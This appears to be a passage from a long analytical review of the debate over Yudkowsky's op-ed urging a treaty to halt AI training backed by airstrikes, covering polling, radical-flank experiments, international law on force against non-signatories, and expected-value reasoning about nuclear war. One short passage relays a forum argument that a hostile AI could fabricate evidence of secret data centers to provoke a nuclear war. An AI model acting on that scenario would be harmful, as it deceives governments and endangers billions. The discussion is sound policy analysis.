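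All four friends favoured more caution. One couldn't see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but thought development should slow drastically if experts believed it possible. Another found the article hard to argue with and thought it obvious that people should slow down. A third wanted safeguards but called the piece overwrought, and compared one step of the argument to Descartes' attempt to prove God's existence from the definition of God. The fourth remained optimistic about AI and found the tone a little over the top, but agreed that there should be more safeguards. In the summaries lilly posted, nobody complained about the airstrikes. The two who criticised the tone both linked it to missing steps in the argument.

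Four thoughtful friends of one forum user are a tiny and unusual sample, as she acknowledged. They also read the article because a friend had asked them to, which may have made them more patient than someone who came across the headline on Twitter. Still, their answers are evidence against the claim that any newcomer would recoil from the article. Thibodeau said he would share it with his own friends, most of them in rural Canada. If the earlier comment was his, he had partly changed his mind by then. He said the article had "blown up" far more than he expected. He didn't know whether a treaty was possible, but he was beginning to see a path to much more investment in alignment. His example was that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, had just followed Yudkowsky on Twitter, though this is weak evidence that Bezos would donate.

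Mowshowitz cited a poll in which 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end human life on Earth. YouGov (2023) had surveyed 20,810 adults on 3 April, five days after the op-ed, and found 19% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Critics of the poll suspected that earlier questions had primed respondents, since one mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". So a few days later YouGov asked another 1,000 people without that lead-in, listing AI as one of nine possible causes of extinction, and again found a total of 46%.

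This shows that many Americans were willing to take the idea seriously in the weeks after the article appeared. It can't show whether the article made them more or less willing, because Mowshowitz gave no earlier figure. The concern may also have been shallow. In the second survey, only 43% were concerned about human extinction in general, fewer than were concerned about AI causing it, which YouGov took as a sign that naming a cause makes people more worried. And 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, so Yudkowsky was asking the public to accept a greater nuclear risk in order to reduce the risk from AI, which worried fewer people. Between 57% and 69% supported a six-month pause in some AI development, depending on the survey and the wording, but such a pause is much less drastic than a permanent ban enforced by bombing.

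Later polls don't settle the matter. Concern about extinction by AI fell to 43% when YouGov (2023) repeated the question in November, and to 39% in a survey by YouGov (2024), before rising again during 2025. A critic could attribute the decline to delayed damage from the passage, but the novelty of ChatGPT was also wearing off, and these figures can't separate the two effects. Public worry also doesn't necessarily put pressure on politicians. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% placed AI among their two most important issues.

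### Whether an extreme voice helps moderates

One forum commenter thought the op-ed might even improve the standing of more moderate people. Campaigns on climate, racial justice and animal rights all include some people who call for extreme measures, and the commenter had seen a little evidence that these people increase support for moderate groups. Social scientists call them a movement's radical flank. A radical flank may make moderate groups look more reasonable by comparison, or it may get them blamed as well.

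*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants. In the climate experiment, everyone first read about a group called Climate Action Today. Some read that it wanted to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years, and others that it wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. The group's tactics varied independently of its goal. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated it.

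Average support for the moderate group was 73.2 when the first group had used radical tactics and 69.3 when it had been peaceful. The gain was about a seventh of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individual answers vary. The experiment on animal rights produced a gain of about the same relative size, so both experiments found a real but small effect.

The benefit to moderates also came from the first group's tactics. In the climate experiment, that group's agenda had no significant effect on any rating of the moderate group. Yudkowsky had a radical agenda but used a very conventional tactic, writing for a magazine. The closest match in the experiment is a peaceful group with extreme demands, and Simpson and colleagues give little reason to think that such a group helps or harms moderates. Readers who believed he was calling for violence might have reacted as if he had used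 a radical tactic, but then the benefit to moderates would depend on the misreading that his defenders were trying to correct.

In the animal rights experiment, the radical group's own average support fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when it was given a radical agenda, a larger drop than radical tactics caused. This fits the view that credibility belongs to individuals, so Yudkowsky would lose standing while others keep theirs.

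Results elsewhere are mixed. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) had participants read invented news stories about two protest groups that were both peaceful, both violent, or one peaceful and one violent. Among 485 people in Britain, the peaceful group gained support from the contrast with a violent one. Among 455 in the United States, the contrast mainly reduced support for the violent group. Dasch and colleagues also cite a Barcelona study in which an unexpected riot reduced support for the protest movement it grew out of. In six experiments described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, extreme protest made people identify less with the cause itself.

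Simpson and colleagues warned that their participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes a contrast more likely. They also warned that opponents could weaken the effect by persuading the public that the two groups are the same. Something similar may have happened at the White House. Doocy presented the letter and the MIRI expert separately, but Jean-Pierre answered his question about the expert with "We have seen the letter." She may have been repeating her prepared answer.

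These experiments all measure public opinion, whereas Thibodeau was worried about potential collaborators. The op-ed could have made voters more concerned about AI while making developers and officials less willing to work with the people who study its risks. It also appeared amid publicity for the open letter and only months after ChatGPT's release, so changes in opinion that spring had several possible causes.

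A better test would be to give some readers the whole op-ed and others a copy without the two sentences, then ask both groups what they think of other AI safety researchers. That would still miss much of the harm the critics had in mind, because an official who decides against a meeting seldom explains that a magazine article put her off, and the researcher may never learn that a meeting was possible. With so little evidence, people involved in the dispute still disagreed in 2025 about the damage.

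## Whether striking a country outside the treaty is treaty enforcement

The op-ed's defenders said Yudkowsky had only asked for a treaty backed by force. But he wanted governments to be willing to bomb a country that had not joined it. A government accepts a treaty's rules, and perhaps the penalties for breaking them, by joining, which raises the question of what a strike on a country outside the treaty would enforce. That question remains even for someone who doesn't mind how the op-ed sounded to officials.

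### The argument over outsiders

The disagreement came up in the first comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. One supporter praised the proposal as the view that international treaties "with teeth" are plausibly necessary. Another commenter replied that the proposal went much further, because Yudkowsky wanted attacks on any country building AI above a certain level, whether or not it had signed the treaty. "That is not a treaty enforcement mechanism," the commenter wrote, objecting that talk of "teeth" obscured a proposal for war.

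The defender who invoked the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons, was answering this objection. The defender expected members to retaliate even against a country that had never signed, and thought the convention's advocates would have considered that acceptable.

The comparison is appealing because an engineered plague, like a superhuman AI, would not stop at a border. Most people would probably want somebody to act against a government that was openly producing such a plague. But they would want this just as much if the convention had never existed, so their reason seems to be the danger rather than the treaty.

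A critic on LessWrong thought nuclear weapons were a better comparison. The critic argued that Israel, India and Pakistan never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and were left alone to build their bombs, whereas Yudkowsky wanted his treaty's members to bomb countries outside it. Someone replied that the analogy was imperfect because a ban on artificial general intelligence would treat its creation as a tipping point that must never be reached.

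Yudkowsky had conceded that his plan was extraordinary, but he thought waiting for every country to volunteer was worse. "There's extraordinary, and then there's impossible," he wrote.

Countries outside a coalition can also weaken it without building anything dangerous. A writer on LessWrong pointed out that members would have to pay to monitor non-signatories, which might discourage small countries from joining, and that a member could secretly move forbidden research to a country outside the agreement. These are good reasons for a coalition to want power over non-signatories, but they don't give it a right to use force against them.

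### What a treaty can require of a country that has not signed

Under Article 34 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty cannot create "obligations or rights for a third State without its consent", and Article 35 requires that state to accept any obligation expressly and in writing. If Britain, China and the United States ban large training runs and Russia stays out, a Russian training run does not violate their treaty.

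According to a scholarly commentary on *Article 34*, the rule is not absolute. Under Article 38, a treaty rule can come to bind outsiders as customary law, which develops when states widely follow a practice and regard it as a legal duty. A ban on training might eventually reach that point, but probably not in its first years, when the coalition would need it most. Even then, a country that had objected from the start could claim an exemption.

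Yudkowsky's defenders have a better legal argument based on the duties countries owe each other even without a treaty. In 1941, arbitrators ruled on a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes had damaged land in the United States. They held that a state may not let anyone use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. A data center that might kill everyone in neighbouring countries sounds like a much worse breach of the same duty. However, the arbitrators required clear and convincing evidence of injury, which nobody could produce about an AI that did not yet exist. They also ordered compensation and controls on the smelter, and did not authorize the United States to use force.

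The coalition also could not legally bind other countries by threatening them with force until they joined. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if it was obtained by threatening force in violation of the United Nations Charter.

### When countries may use force

Even if a country has broken a legal duty, other countries might not be allowed to attack it. That depends mostly on the United Nations Charter. Article 2(4) forbids members to threaten or use force against the territory or political independence of any state, with no exception for states that have broken a treaty or refused to sign one.

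The ban on threats is a problem for Yudkowsky's proposal because he wanted the allies to announce well in advance that they would strike. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that if using force would be illegal in a given case, threatening to use it would be illegal too. So if the strike would be unlawful, the warning meant to make it unnecessary probably would be too.

The Charter allows force in two situations. One is self-defence, which Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers think a state may also act against an attack that is about to begin. They often cite an American formula from the 1840s, which requires that the need be instant and overwhelming and leave no choice of means. A half-built data center is hard to treat as such an attack, because its owner may not want to hurt anyone and the remaining months of construction leave time for other measures.

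A defender could reply that waiting makes no sense if the danger will become imminent only when it is too late to stop. The US government made a similar argument about terrorists and weapons of mass destruction in 2002, and most international lawyers did not accept it. If they accepted it for AI, any government could attack first over any technology it sincerely thought catastrophic.

The other situation is authorisation by the Security Council. Under Article 39, the Council decides whether something is a threat to the peace. It can then order sanctions, and if it thinks sanctions would be inadequate, Article 42 lets it take action "by air, sea, or land forces". Its members have read "threat to the peace" broadly enough to include the Ebola outbreak of 2014, so they could presumably include a training run they believed might kill everyone. The target country would not need to have signed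 anything about AI, because Article 25 already commits all UN members to carrying out the Council's decisions.

### What the arms treaties provide

The Biological Weapons Convention (1972) doesn't authorise its members to attack anyone. Article V asks them to consult each other about problems. Under Article VI, a member that finds another member in breach may complain to the Security Council, and members must cooperate if the Council investigates. In an introduction to the convention written for the United Nations, the international lawyer Tuzmukhamedov (2021) presents these steps as a substitute for the inspection system the convention lacks. The procedure applies only to members, and a member can leave on three months' notice.

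Russia tried the procedure after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) describes how Russia accused the United States of funding forbidden biological work in Ukraine, called a formal meeting of the convention's members, and then complained to the Security Council. That November the Council voted down Russia's request for an investigation.

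If the convention had entitled members to bomb a suspected weapons laboratory, Russia could have claimed to be enforcing it. A shutdown treaty that allowed airstrikes on suspected AI clusters would need someone other than the attacker to judge the evidence, but the op-ed mentions only an intelligence report.

The forum defender may still be right that the convention's members would attack a non-member that was openly making plague weapons. But this is a prediction about what frightened governments would do, and the convention would not authorise the attack.

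The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a more developed system. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that members are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, inspectors who find a breach should report it to the agency's director general, who reports it to a board of 35 countries. If the board agrees, it informs the agency's members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The agency's own penalties are mild. Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat's *IAEA Safeguards Sanctions* lists suspending, ending and withdrawing nuclear assistance. Anything harsher is up to the Security Council, which the IAEA's statute describes as having the main responsibility for peace and security.

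The preamble of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* repeats the UN Charter's ban on force. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), who helped negotiate the treaty, quote the clause that lets a country withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. In 2003, North Korea announced that it was using this clause. The treaty affects outsiders mainly through trade, since members may not supply nuclear material to a country without nuclear weapons unless inspectors can monitor the material. A shutdown treaty could similarly forbid its members to sell AI chips to outsiders, without airstrikes.

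A commenter under *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* knew of no treaty that allows force against a non-signatory unless the non-signatory attacks first, as in a defensive alliance like NATO. They added that many experts once expected nuclear weapons to spread much further than they did, yet governments never signed "a treaty to bomb anyone we think has a reactor". Countries that did use force against proliferation acted without such an agreement.

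### Osirak and the Syrian reactor

Israel's raid of 7 June 1981, which destroyed the unfinished Osirak reactor near Baghdad, was the example both sides discussed most. Yudkowsky cited it as a precedent for striking a non-signatory, but Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970, and Israel had never joined. The raid therefore reversed his scenario, because a country outside the treaty bombed one inside it.

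The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 487 (1981)* twelve days later. The Council strongly condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter and noted the IAEA's testimony that inspections in Iraq had been satisfactory so far. It called the raid a serious threat to the whole inspection system, considered Iraq entitled to redress, and told Israel to refrain from such attacks "or threats thereof". According to the Council's voting record, all fifteen members, including the United States, voted in favour, but the resolution imposed no sanctions.

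The commenter who knew of no treaty like Yudkowsky's thought Israel had been right to bomb Osirak, but said an unlawful raid that no treaty had authorized could not be a precedent for a treaty authorizing such raids. The point about precedent seems right. Osirak shows that a government can carry out such a strike and escape serious punishment. The closest parallel to Yudkowsky's proposal came after the raid, when Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin announced that Israel would not let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction, but that was one country's policy and other countries had not agreed to it.

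Yudkowsky also said that without the raid, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Historians disagree about this. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, working from Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that the attack set off a new, secret weapons programme, which had brought Iraq close to a bomb a decade after the raid. A supporter of the raid can answer that Iraq lost its route to plutonium and still had no bomb in 1990. Either way, the raid didn't end Iraq's nuclear ambitions, and dismantling the programme took a war in 1991 and years of intrusive inspections.

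A forum commenter added the example of Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected reactor in eastern Syria. Syria also belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This time the Security Council did not condemn Israel, which did not officially admit the attack until 2018. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared, and reported Syria to the Council, which took no action.

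The strike seems to have worked better than the one on Iraq, since Syria cleared the site and is not known to have built another reactor. Syria had depended heavily on North Korean help and fell into civil war a few years later, whereas Iraq had money and many scientists of its own. The same difference would probably matter for AI, since a country that had smuggled in all its chips might struggle to replace a bombed cluster, while one with its own chip industry could rebuild, perhaps underground.

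The commenter who raised these two cases said that both had led to threats and proxy conflict but not war, and accepted that "all bets are off" with nuclear-armed states. Another commenter, Jason, pointed out that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons, and that nobody was suggesting bombing Russia over its conduct in Ukraine. The two raids therefore provide little evidence about Yudkowsky's Russian example, though they remain relevant to most countries that might stay outside a treaty.

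### The strikes on Iran

Two years after the op-ed, Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, which inspectors had been monitoring for decades. Iran belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA's board had just found it in breach of its inspection agreement. At first sight, the strikes look like the enforcement that Yudkowsky's defenders had in mind.

The timing makes it a poor example. As The Express Tribune (2026) reported, the board made its finding on 12 June 2025, and Israel began bombing a day later. The board needed a separate resolution to report the breach to the Security Council and passed one only in September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against it. Israel and the United States therefore attacked about fifteen months before the case reached the Security Council, the only body that could have authorised the attacks.

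The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025), a statement to the board, said that six earlier Council resolutions were back in force and legally required Iran to suspend all uranium enrichment. The Non-Proliferation Treaty itself does not forbid enrichment for peaceful purposes, so the Council can impose stricter limits on a country than the treaty does. None of the six resolutions authorised force.

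The attacks also made inspection harder. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* says that the IAEA has not been able to inspect the sites bombed in June 2025, and that it stopped almost all inspections in Iran when Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026. In June 2026 the IAEA's board was still asking Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. By September, according to The Gleaner (2026), the war had lasted more than six months, and Iran had just struck American targets in Jordan.

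Iran's leaders might have restricted inspectors anyway, and the bombing did destroy equipment. But a coalition enforcing an AI ban would face the same trade-off. After an airstrike, it would want to know how many chips had survived and where they had gone, and the bombed country would have little reason to let inspectors in.

### When the treaty defence holds

The defence works best for countries that have signed, though signing alone isn't enough. Under Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the other members normally respond to a serious breach by suspending or ending the treaty. For an AI ban this would be useless or worse, since it would free everyone else to start training too. But Article 60 also allows a treaty to set its own remedies, so members could agree in advance to let the others destroy a forbidden data center on their territory.

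A few treaties contain something similar. The African Union's founding act lets the Union intervene in a member state over genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. In a 1960 treaty, Britain, Greece and Turkey reserved a right to act to preserve the constitutional order of Cyprus, and Turkey cited it when it invaded in 1974. Lawyers still dispute whether such a clause can justify force if the government under attack objects at the time. Even so, a country bombed under a clause it had freely signed would have a weaker complaint than one that had refused to sign. The drafters would also have to limit withdrawal, or a member could give notice, wait three months and build its cluster as an outsider.

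The coalition's best legal route against non-signatories is the Security Council. In 2004, as Tuzmukhamedov mentions, the Council unanimously ordered all states, whichever treaties they had joined, not to help private groups obtain weapons of mass destruction. It could likewise order every country to stop large training runs, and authorise a strike on one that refused. That strike would properly count as enforcement, but of the Council's order rather than the shutdown treaty.

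A LessWrong commenter imagined a ban run along these lines by the Security Council's five permanent members, who would be much more patient with one another than with other countries. This might work against North Korea, Yudkowsky's example in 2026, if China and Russia agreed. It could not work against Russia, his example in 2023, because a permanent member can veto the use of force, including a strike on its own data center. The UN Charter makes a party to a dispute abstain from votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on military action.

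Without the UN Security Council's approval, a strike on a non-signatory would be illegal on the usual reading of the UN Charter. This also weakens Yudkowsky's answer to the charge that he had called for violence, because his answer relied on the difference between lawful and unlawful force. A coalition can't make force lawful by announcing when it will use it, although his strike would follow a publicly declared rule and the target would have been warned.

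His defenders can argue that governments should sometimes break the law. When NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without the Council's authorisation, an independent commission on Kosovo called the campaign illegal but legitimate, because diplomacy had failed and the bombing freed most of Kosovo's population from oppression. Someone who expects an unmonitored data center to kill everyone could likewise call destroying it illegal but legitimate. Yudkowsky's note did not rule out that unlawful force could be justified. But that argument depends entirely on how likely the data center is to kill people and what would happen after the strike, not on the treaty.

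## Whether the risk of nuclear war could be worth running

On 30 March 2023, the day after TIME published the op-ed, the pseudonymous critic titotal (2023) attacked the policy on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Nuclear brinksmanship is not a good AI x-risk strategy*. ("X-risk" is existential risk, which includes human extinction.) titotal took Yudkowsky to want governments to threaten data centers in nuclear-armed countries, and offered to correct the post if he had meant something else. Yudkowsky confirmed this reading the next day in his second note to *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, though he meant a conventional strike.

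titotal did not condemn Yudkowsky, and thought the proposal might make sense for someone with a p(doom) near 100%. But most of the forum's readers thought extinction much less likely, and the post was for them.

### Ultimatums to nuclear powers

titotal imagined Xi Jinping coming to see AI as an imminent threat to everyone and giving the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, or China would bomb data centers in Silicon Valley. titotal put the chance of the Americans complying below 1%. They would suspect a bluff, and they would expect that giving in would lead China to issue more ultimatums and other countries to do the same. They might speed up AI research, hoping to develop a defence against nuclear weapons, while cutting corners on safety and hiding their data centers. When the six months ran out, China would have to back down or risk nuclear war, and AI would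 be no safer either way.

As titotal acknowledged, the coalition in Yudkowsky's plan would attack only as a last resort. But if a nuclear power refused to join and negotiations failed, the coalition would be in the same position as China.

A commenter called RobertM thought this missed the point of the treaty. A blackmailer makes a threat to extract something and asks for more if it works, whereas the coalition would only want to make sure that no data center capable of large training runs existed. RobertM doubted that governments in 2023 would understand the difference, but thought that in a world that had managed to pass such a treaty, many officials would have learned enough about the danger to see that the coalition's threat wasn't ordinary power politics.

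Yudkowsky wanted the ceiling on computing power to fall over time, which weakens RobertM's reply. The coalition would have to make stricter demands later, and a suspicious government could easily see them as the escalation titotal described. titotal conceded that the threat might work after a disaster. If an AI trained on a cluster the size of GPT-4's had already killed millions of people, both sides might regard large clusters as worse than nuclear weapons.

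Nuclear powers have sometimes given way under threat. In 1962, the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba while the United States was preparing to attack them, but in return it got a promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. In 1969, Soviet hints of a strike on China's nuclear sites helped bring China to talks about their border, but China kept its weapons. So titotal's 1% may be too low for a demand that comes with a good offer, though it seems about right for a demand that a country give up something it considers vital and get nothing in return.

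The North Korean example in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* is much more favorable to Yudkowsky's argument than Xi's ultimatum is. The United States and China would make the demand together, and North Korea does nearly all its trade with China. Yudkowsky doubted that North Korea would retaliate with nuclear weapons because this "wouldn't end well for them" and they probably knew it.

The worry about precedent supports Yudkowsky's argument here, because if North Korea could escape the ban by threatening retaliation, every other nuclear power would learn that it could too. But North Korea built its bombs to deter foreign attacks, and its leaders might not be able to tell whether incoming missiles were aimed at a data center or at them. The example is also weak evidence that the policy would work against Russia, which could do far more damage in retaliation.

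### Better options, poor countries and a scheming AI

According to titotal, a world willing to risk nuclear war over AI would have other options. It could spend billions or even trillions on alignment research and recruit the best people in every field. It could cut a defiant country off from trade, chips and the internet. With that much effort going into safety, most people would also estimate a lower risk of extinction than they did in 2023, which would make risking nuclear war look even worse.

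Larks replied that the world already takes murder seriously and still needs armed police. David Mathers objected that this reasoning would justify state violence against any threat, while titotal's arguments were about one particular threat. Mathers seems right, since policing doesn't usually carry a risk comparable to nuclear war.

Daniel Eth, who had defended the op-ed in the forum's main discussion, answered that most countries might take the risk seriously while a few carried on developing AI despite everything the others tried. More money for alignment wouldn't help, he argued, if one of those few finished a dangerous system first.

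titotal also thought the policy was wrong in itself. In the example, Uganda tries to build an AI for medical research, hoping to cure a disease that is plaguing the country. Foreigners with whom it has signed no treaty order it to stop, and bomb it if it refuses. titotal thought this would remain wrong even if they offered compensation. Effective altruists were especially sensitive to such arguments in early 2023. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of their largest donors, had collapsed in a fraud scandal a few months before, and they had been telling each other not to do unethical things for good causes.

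RobertM compared Uganda to someone who forces others to play Russian roulette for some unrelated benefit. RobertM argued that if most people agreed a data center carried a 10% risk of extinction, they would stop its owner, even one with innocent motives. RobertM also thought it very unlikely that a poor country would build a data center it knew others would bomb. Eth thought using force against a country that hadn't signed was not necessarily immoral once other methods had failed, but he warned that governments had used false claims about weapons of mass destruction to justify immoral wars.

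The roulette comparison works only if the danger is as high as RobertM supposed. A Ugandan official might estimate the danger at one in a million and notice that the countries giving the orders had already grown rich from earlier AI. Those countries could offer Uganda the medical research it wanted, which would cost them far less than a war.

The post's last argument was that a hostile AI could exploit the policy. An AI that wanted to kill everyone and could survive on its own might try to start a nuclear war. It could spread false evidence of secret clusters in Russia, like the false evidence of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and wait for the coalition to demand that Russia dismantle the clusters.

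RobertM replied that people in that world would already be doomed, and that a nuclear exchange would do the AI a lot of harm. Eth thought it very unlikely that an AI able to outwit all of humanity would need a nuclear war, let alone one that depended on a rule about GPU clusters. These are good replies about a superhuman AI, but people can invent or misread evidence without one. The American and British governments, for example, were wrong about Iraq's weapons before they invaded in 2003. A similar mistake about a data center in Russia could start a nuclear war without reducing the risk from AI.

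### The argument over thresholds

In the discussion under *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, titotal had already called the proposals entirely appropriate for someone who put the risk from AI at about 100%. RobertM thought they could be roughly appropriate at 10 to 20%, and told titotal to "actually run the math". titotal thought it highly unlikely that a 10% risk justified risking nuclear war to prevent "mere" training runs. RobertM answered that this depended on how much each risk changed, and gave the example of Western aid to Ukraine, which many people thought worthwhile even though it might have made nuclear war slightly more likely.

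A commenter called justsaying, who was frightened of AI, thought the policy made sense if the risk of extinction from AI was above 99% and was "absolutely insane" if it was below 20%. Helping Ukraine added only a small risk of nuclear war, justsaying wrote, but bombing Chinese data centers would add far more, because China considered AI a central goal and most people couldn't see the danger. Rob Bensinger disagreed about the threshold, and thought that even a 15% risk of extinction should make people drastically more afraid of AI than of nuclear war.

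justsaying then asked Bensinger for two numbers: the chance of a large nuclear war if the United States bombed a Chinese data center, and the share of the risk from AI that this strategy would remove. The exchange ended there. These were good questions, because Bensinger's 15% shows only that AI is very dangerous, and a policy can fail to reduce a great danger.

### Running the numbers

Let p be the risk of extinction without the policy, and r the share of that risk the policy removes. Let q be the added chance of nuclear war, and L the loss in such a war as a fraction of the loss in extinction. The policy does more good than harm if p × r is greater than q × L.

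As an example with invented values, suppose the policy removes half the risk of extinction and nuclear war is half as bad as extinction. Then r and L are both 0.5, so they cancel out, and the policy breaks even when the added risk of war (q) equals p(doom) (p). Someone with a p(doom) of 99% could accept up to 99 percentage points of added war risk, someone at 10% could accept 10 points, and someone at 1% could accept one. A person therefore doesn't need a p(doom) near 100% to favour the policy. Someone at 10% should favour it if it halved the risk of extinction and added only two points of war risk.

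The trouble is that it might not remove anything like half the danger. This table gives the largest acceptable q for different values of r, with L still at 0.5:

| p(doom) without the policy | Policy removes 50% of the risk | Policy removes 10% | Policy removes 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 20% | 4% |
| 10% | 10% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.04% |

titotal's view belongs in the last column or beyond it. If threats against nuclear powers almost never work, someone at 10% should reject even half a percentage point of added war risk. And if threats make other countries race harder, r is negative and the policy is a mistake at every level of p(doom).

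The formula does exaggerate the harm of war for people who are nearly certain of doom, because it counts war deaths among people AI would have killed anyway. Correcting for this makes little difference for someone who puts the chance of doom at 10%. If the policy raised the risk of war by 10 percentage points, that person would still need it to remove nearly half the danger from AI, while someone at 99% would need it to remove only about one two-thousandth. So titotal could consistently think that threats were almost useless and that Yudkowsky might still reasonably want to try them.

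Few people in the AI industry seem to have given estimates near 99%. A commenter called Linch said that AI researchers in surveys often put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster in single-digit percentages, and that people at OpenAI and DeepMind often gave figures between 0.1% and 10%. For most of them, the decision would depend on r and q.

q is also the product of two probabilities. If there were a 10% chance that the coalition would bomb a nuclear power, and a 50% chance that this would start a nuclear war, q would be 5%. UriKatz, who praised titotal's post, pointed out that AI research was more likely to continue than to kill everyone. A coalition that bombed every forbidden cluster would therefore risk war over many that would have proved harmless.

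### How bad a nuclear war would be

Climate and crop modellers estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. In their scenario, 4,400 nuclear weapons hit cities in those two countries, several American allies and China, killing 360 million people directly. Soot from the fires blocks so much sunlight that crops provide about 90% fewer calories three or four years later. By the end of the second year, 5.3 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the model, or about 80%, have no food. If we count only people now alive, L would be roughly 0.8, and someone with a p(doom) of 10% could accept about 6 percentage points of war risk for a policy that halved the danger from AI.

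This estimate assumes that countries stop trading food. Other researchers have concluded that continued trade, rapid adaptation and large-scale aid could prevent many, and possibly all, of the famine deaths. If only the direct deaths remained, L would fall to about 0.05, and the same person could accept more than 90 points.

The science doesn't settle which is closer to the truth. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review Congress requested in 2021, found uncertainty at every step from the explosions to their effects on society. The uncertainty was greatest about the fires and their smoke, and about how people would respond. The subtitle of Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025), an article on the review, describes scientists as divided.

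A nuclear war with North Korea would probably be much smaller. In the modellers' mildest scenario, India and Pakistan use 100 weapons of roughly the power of the Hiroshima bomb, and about 280 million people die, or about 4% of the people in the model, mostly from hunger. North Korea has half as many weapons by Yudkowsky's count, though some are probably more powerful.

Suppose L is 0.04, a North Korean data center has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and a strike would certainly remove that danger. The strike would be worth it if the chance of nuclear war were below 25%. If the data center had only a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, the chance of nuclear war would have to be below 0.25%. titotal thought the chance that any single cluster would cause the apocalypse was minuscule. That chance could be small even if p(doom) for the world as a whole is high, because the total risk may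 come from hundreds of training runs over many years.

Future generations change the sums even more. People who count them think extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, because nobody would be born afterwards. Even the worst nuclear scenario leaves roughly a billion survivors. If they were sure to rebuild, L might be 0.01 or less, and someone with a p(doom) of only 1% could accept 50 points of war risk for a policy that halved the danger from AI. But if there were a one in ten chance that civilisation never recovered, L would be at least 0.1 and the same person could accept 5 points at most. Yudkowsky's own ranking doesn't depend on these estimates. Devin Kalish, who mostly defended the proposal, observed that Yudkowsky expected some people to survive a nuclear war but nobody to survive AI.

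A formula deserves some suspicion if it can justify a 50% chance of nuclear war to someone who is 99% sure that AI won't kill everyone. Mathers made a similar point on the day of titotal's post. He thought the op-ed should remind effective altruists why they rejected naive utilitarianism, by which he meant doing crazy-sounding things because a quick calculation supports them. Bensinger agreed with the warning but thought the proposal was good.

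Mathers also thought that people who know their estimate is far above most experts' should be cautious about acting on it, even after trying to correct for the disagreement. Otherwise, extreme things will happen whenever a few people are confident enough. He was less worried about Yudkowsky making recommendations to governments, since governments would also hear from experts with lower estimates.

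### The same treaty with sanctions alone

All these calculations compare the policy with doing nothing, which makes the airstrikes look better than they are. Replying to RobertM, titotal proposed comparing two treaties that were identical except that one included bombing data centers in nuclear-armed countries. Their outcomes would differ only if a nuclear power built a forbidden cluster and every other method of stopping it failed.

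Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% without a treaty, 6% with a treaty enforced by sanctions, and 5% with a treaty enforced by both sanctions and the threat of airstrikes. Adding the threat of airstrikes lowers the risk by one point, so with L at 0.5 it is worth at most 2 points of war risk. Comparing the full policy with no treaty would raise that limit to 10 points, but it would wrongly credit the airstrikes with the four-point reduction that came from sanctions.

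A defender could answer that sanctions would achieve less without the threat of airstrikes behind them. RobertM agreed that the coalition would try other things first, but thought those options depended on its willingness to bomb the data center if talks failed. If the treaty would collapse without the threat of airstrikes, nearly everything it achieves should count as a benefit of that threat. Kalish compared the threat to NATO's promise to defend any member that is attacked. Letting an enemy take one country would be less terrible than a global nuclear war, but NATO members accept some risk of that war because a believable promise protects them all.

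NATO's promise is easier to believe, however, because it applies to an invasion that everyone can see. Kalish admitted that promises that risk nuclear war and rules about which weapons countries may build had existed separately, and that Yudkowsky was combining them. UriKatz thought a treaty could rule out nuclear war over AI entirely and still be enforced in plenty of other ways.

The coalition could also threaten only countries without nuclear weapons, which would avoid most of the war risk. justsaying at first objected mainly to bombing nuclear powers, but later edited the comment to say they probably opposed strikes on weaker countries too. Yudkowsky couldn't accept exempting nuclear powers, because that would leave Russia free to build the cluster he wanted the allies to destroy.

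## Whether the passage encourages private violence

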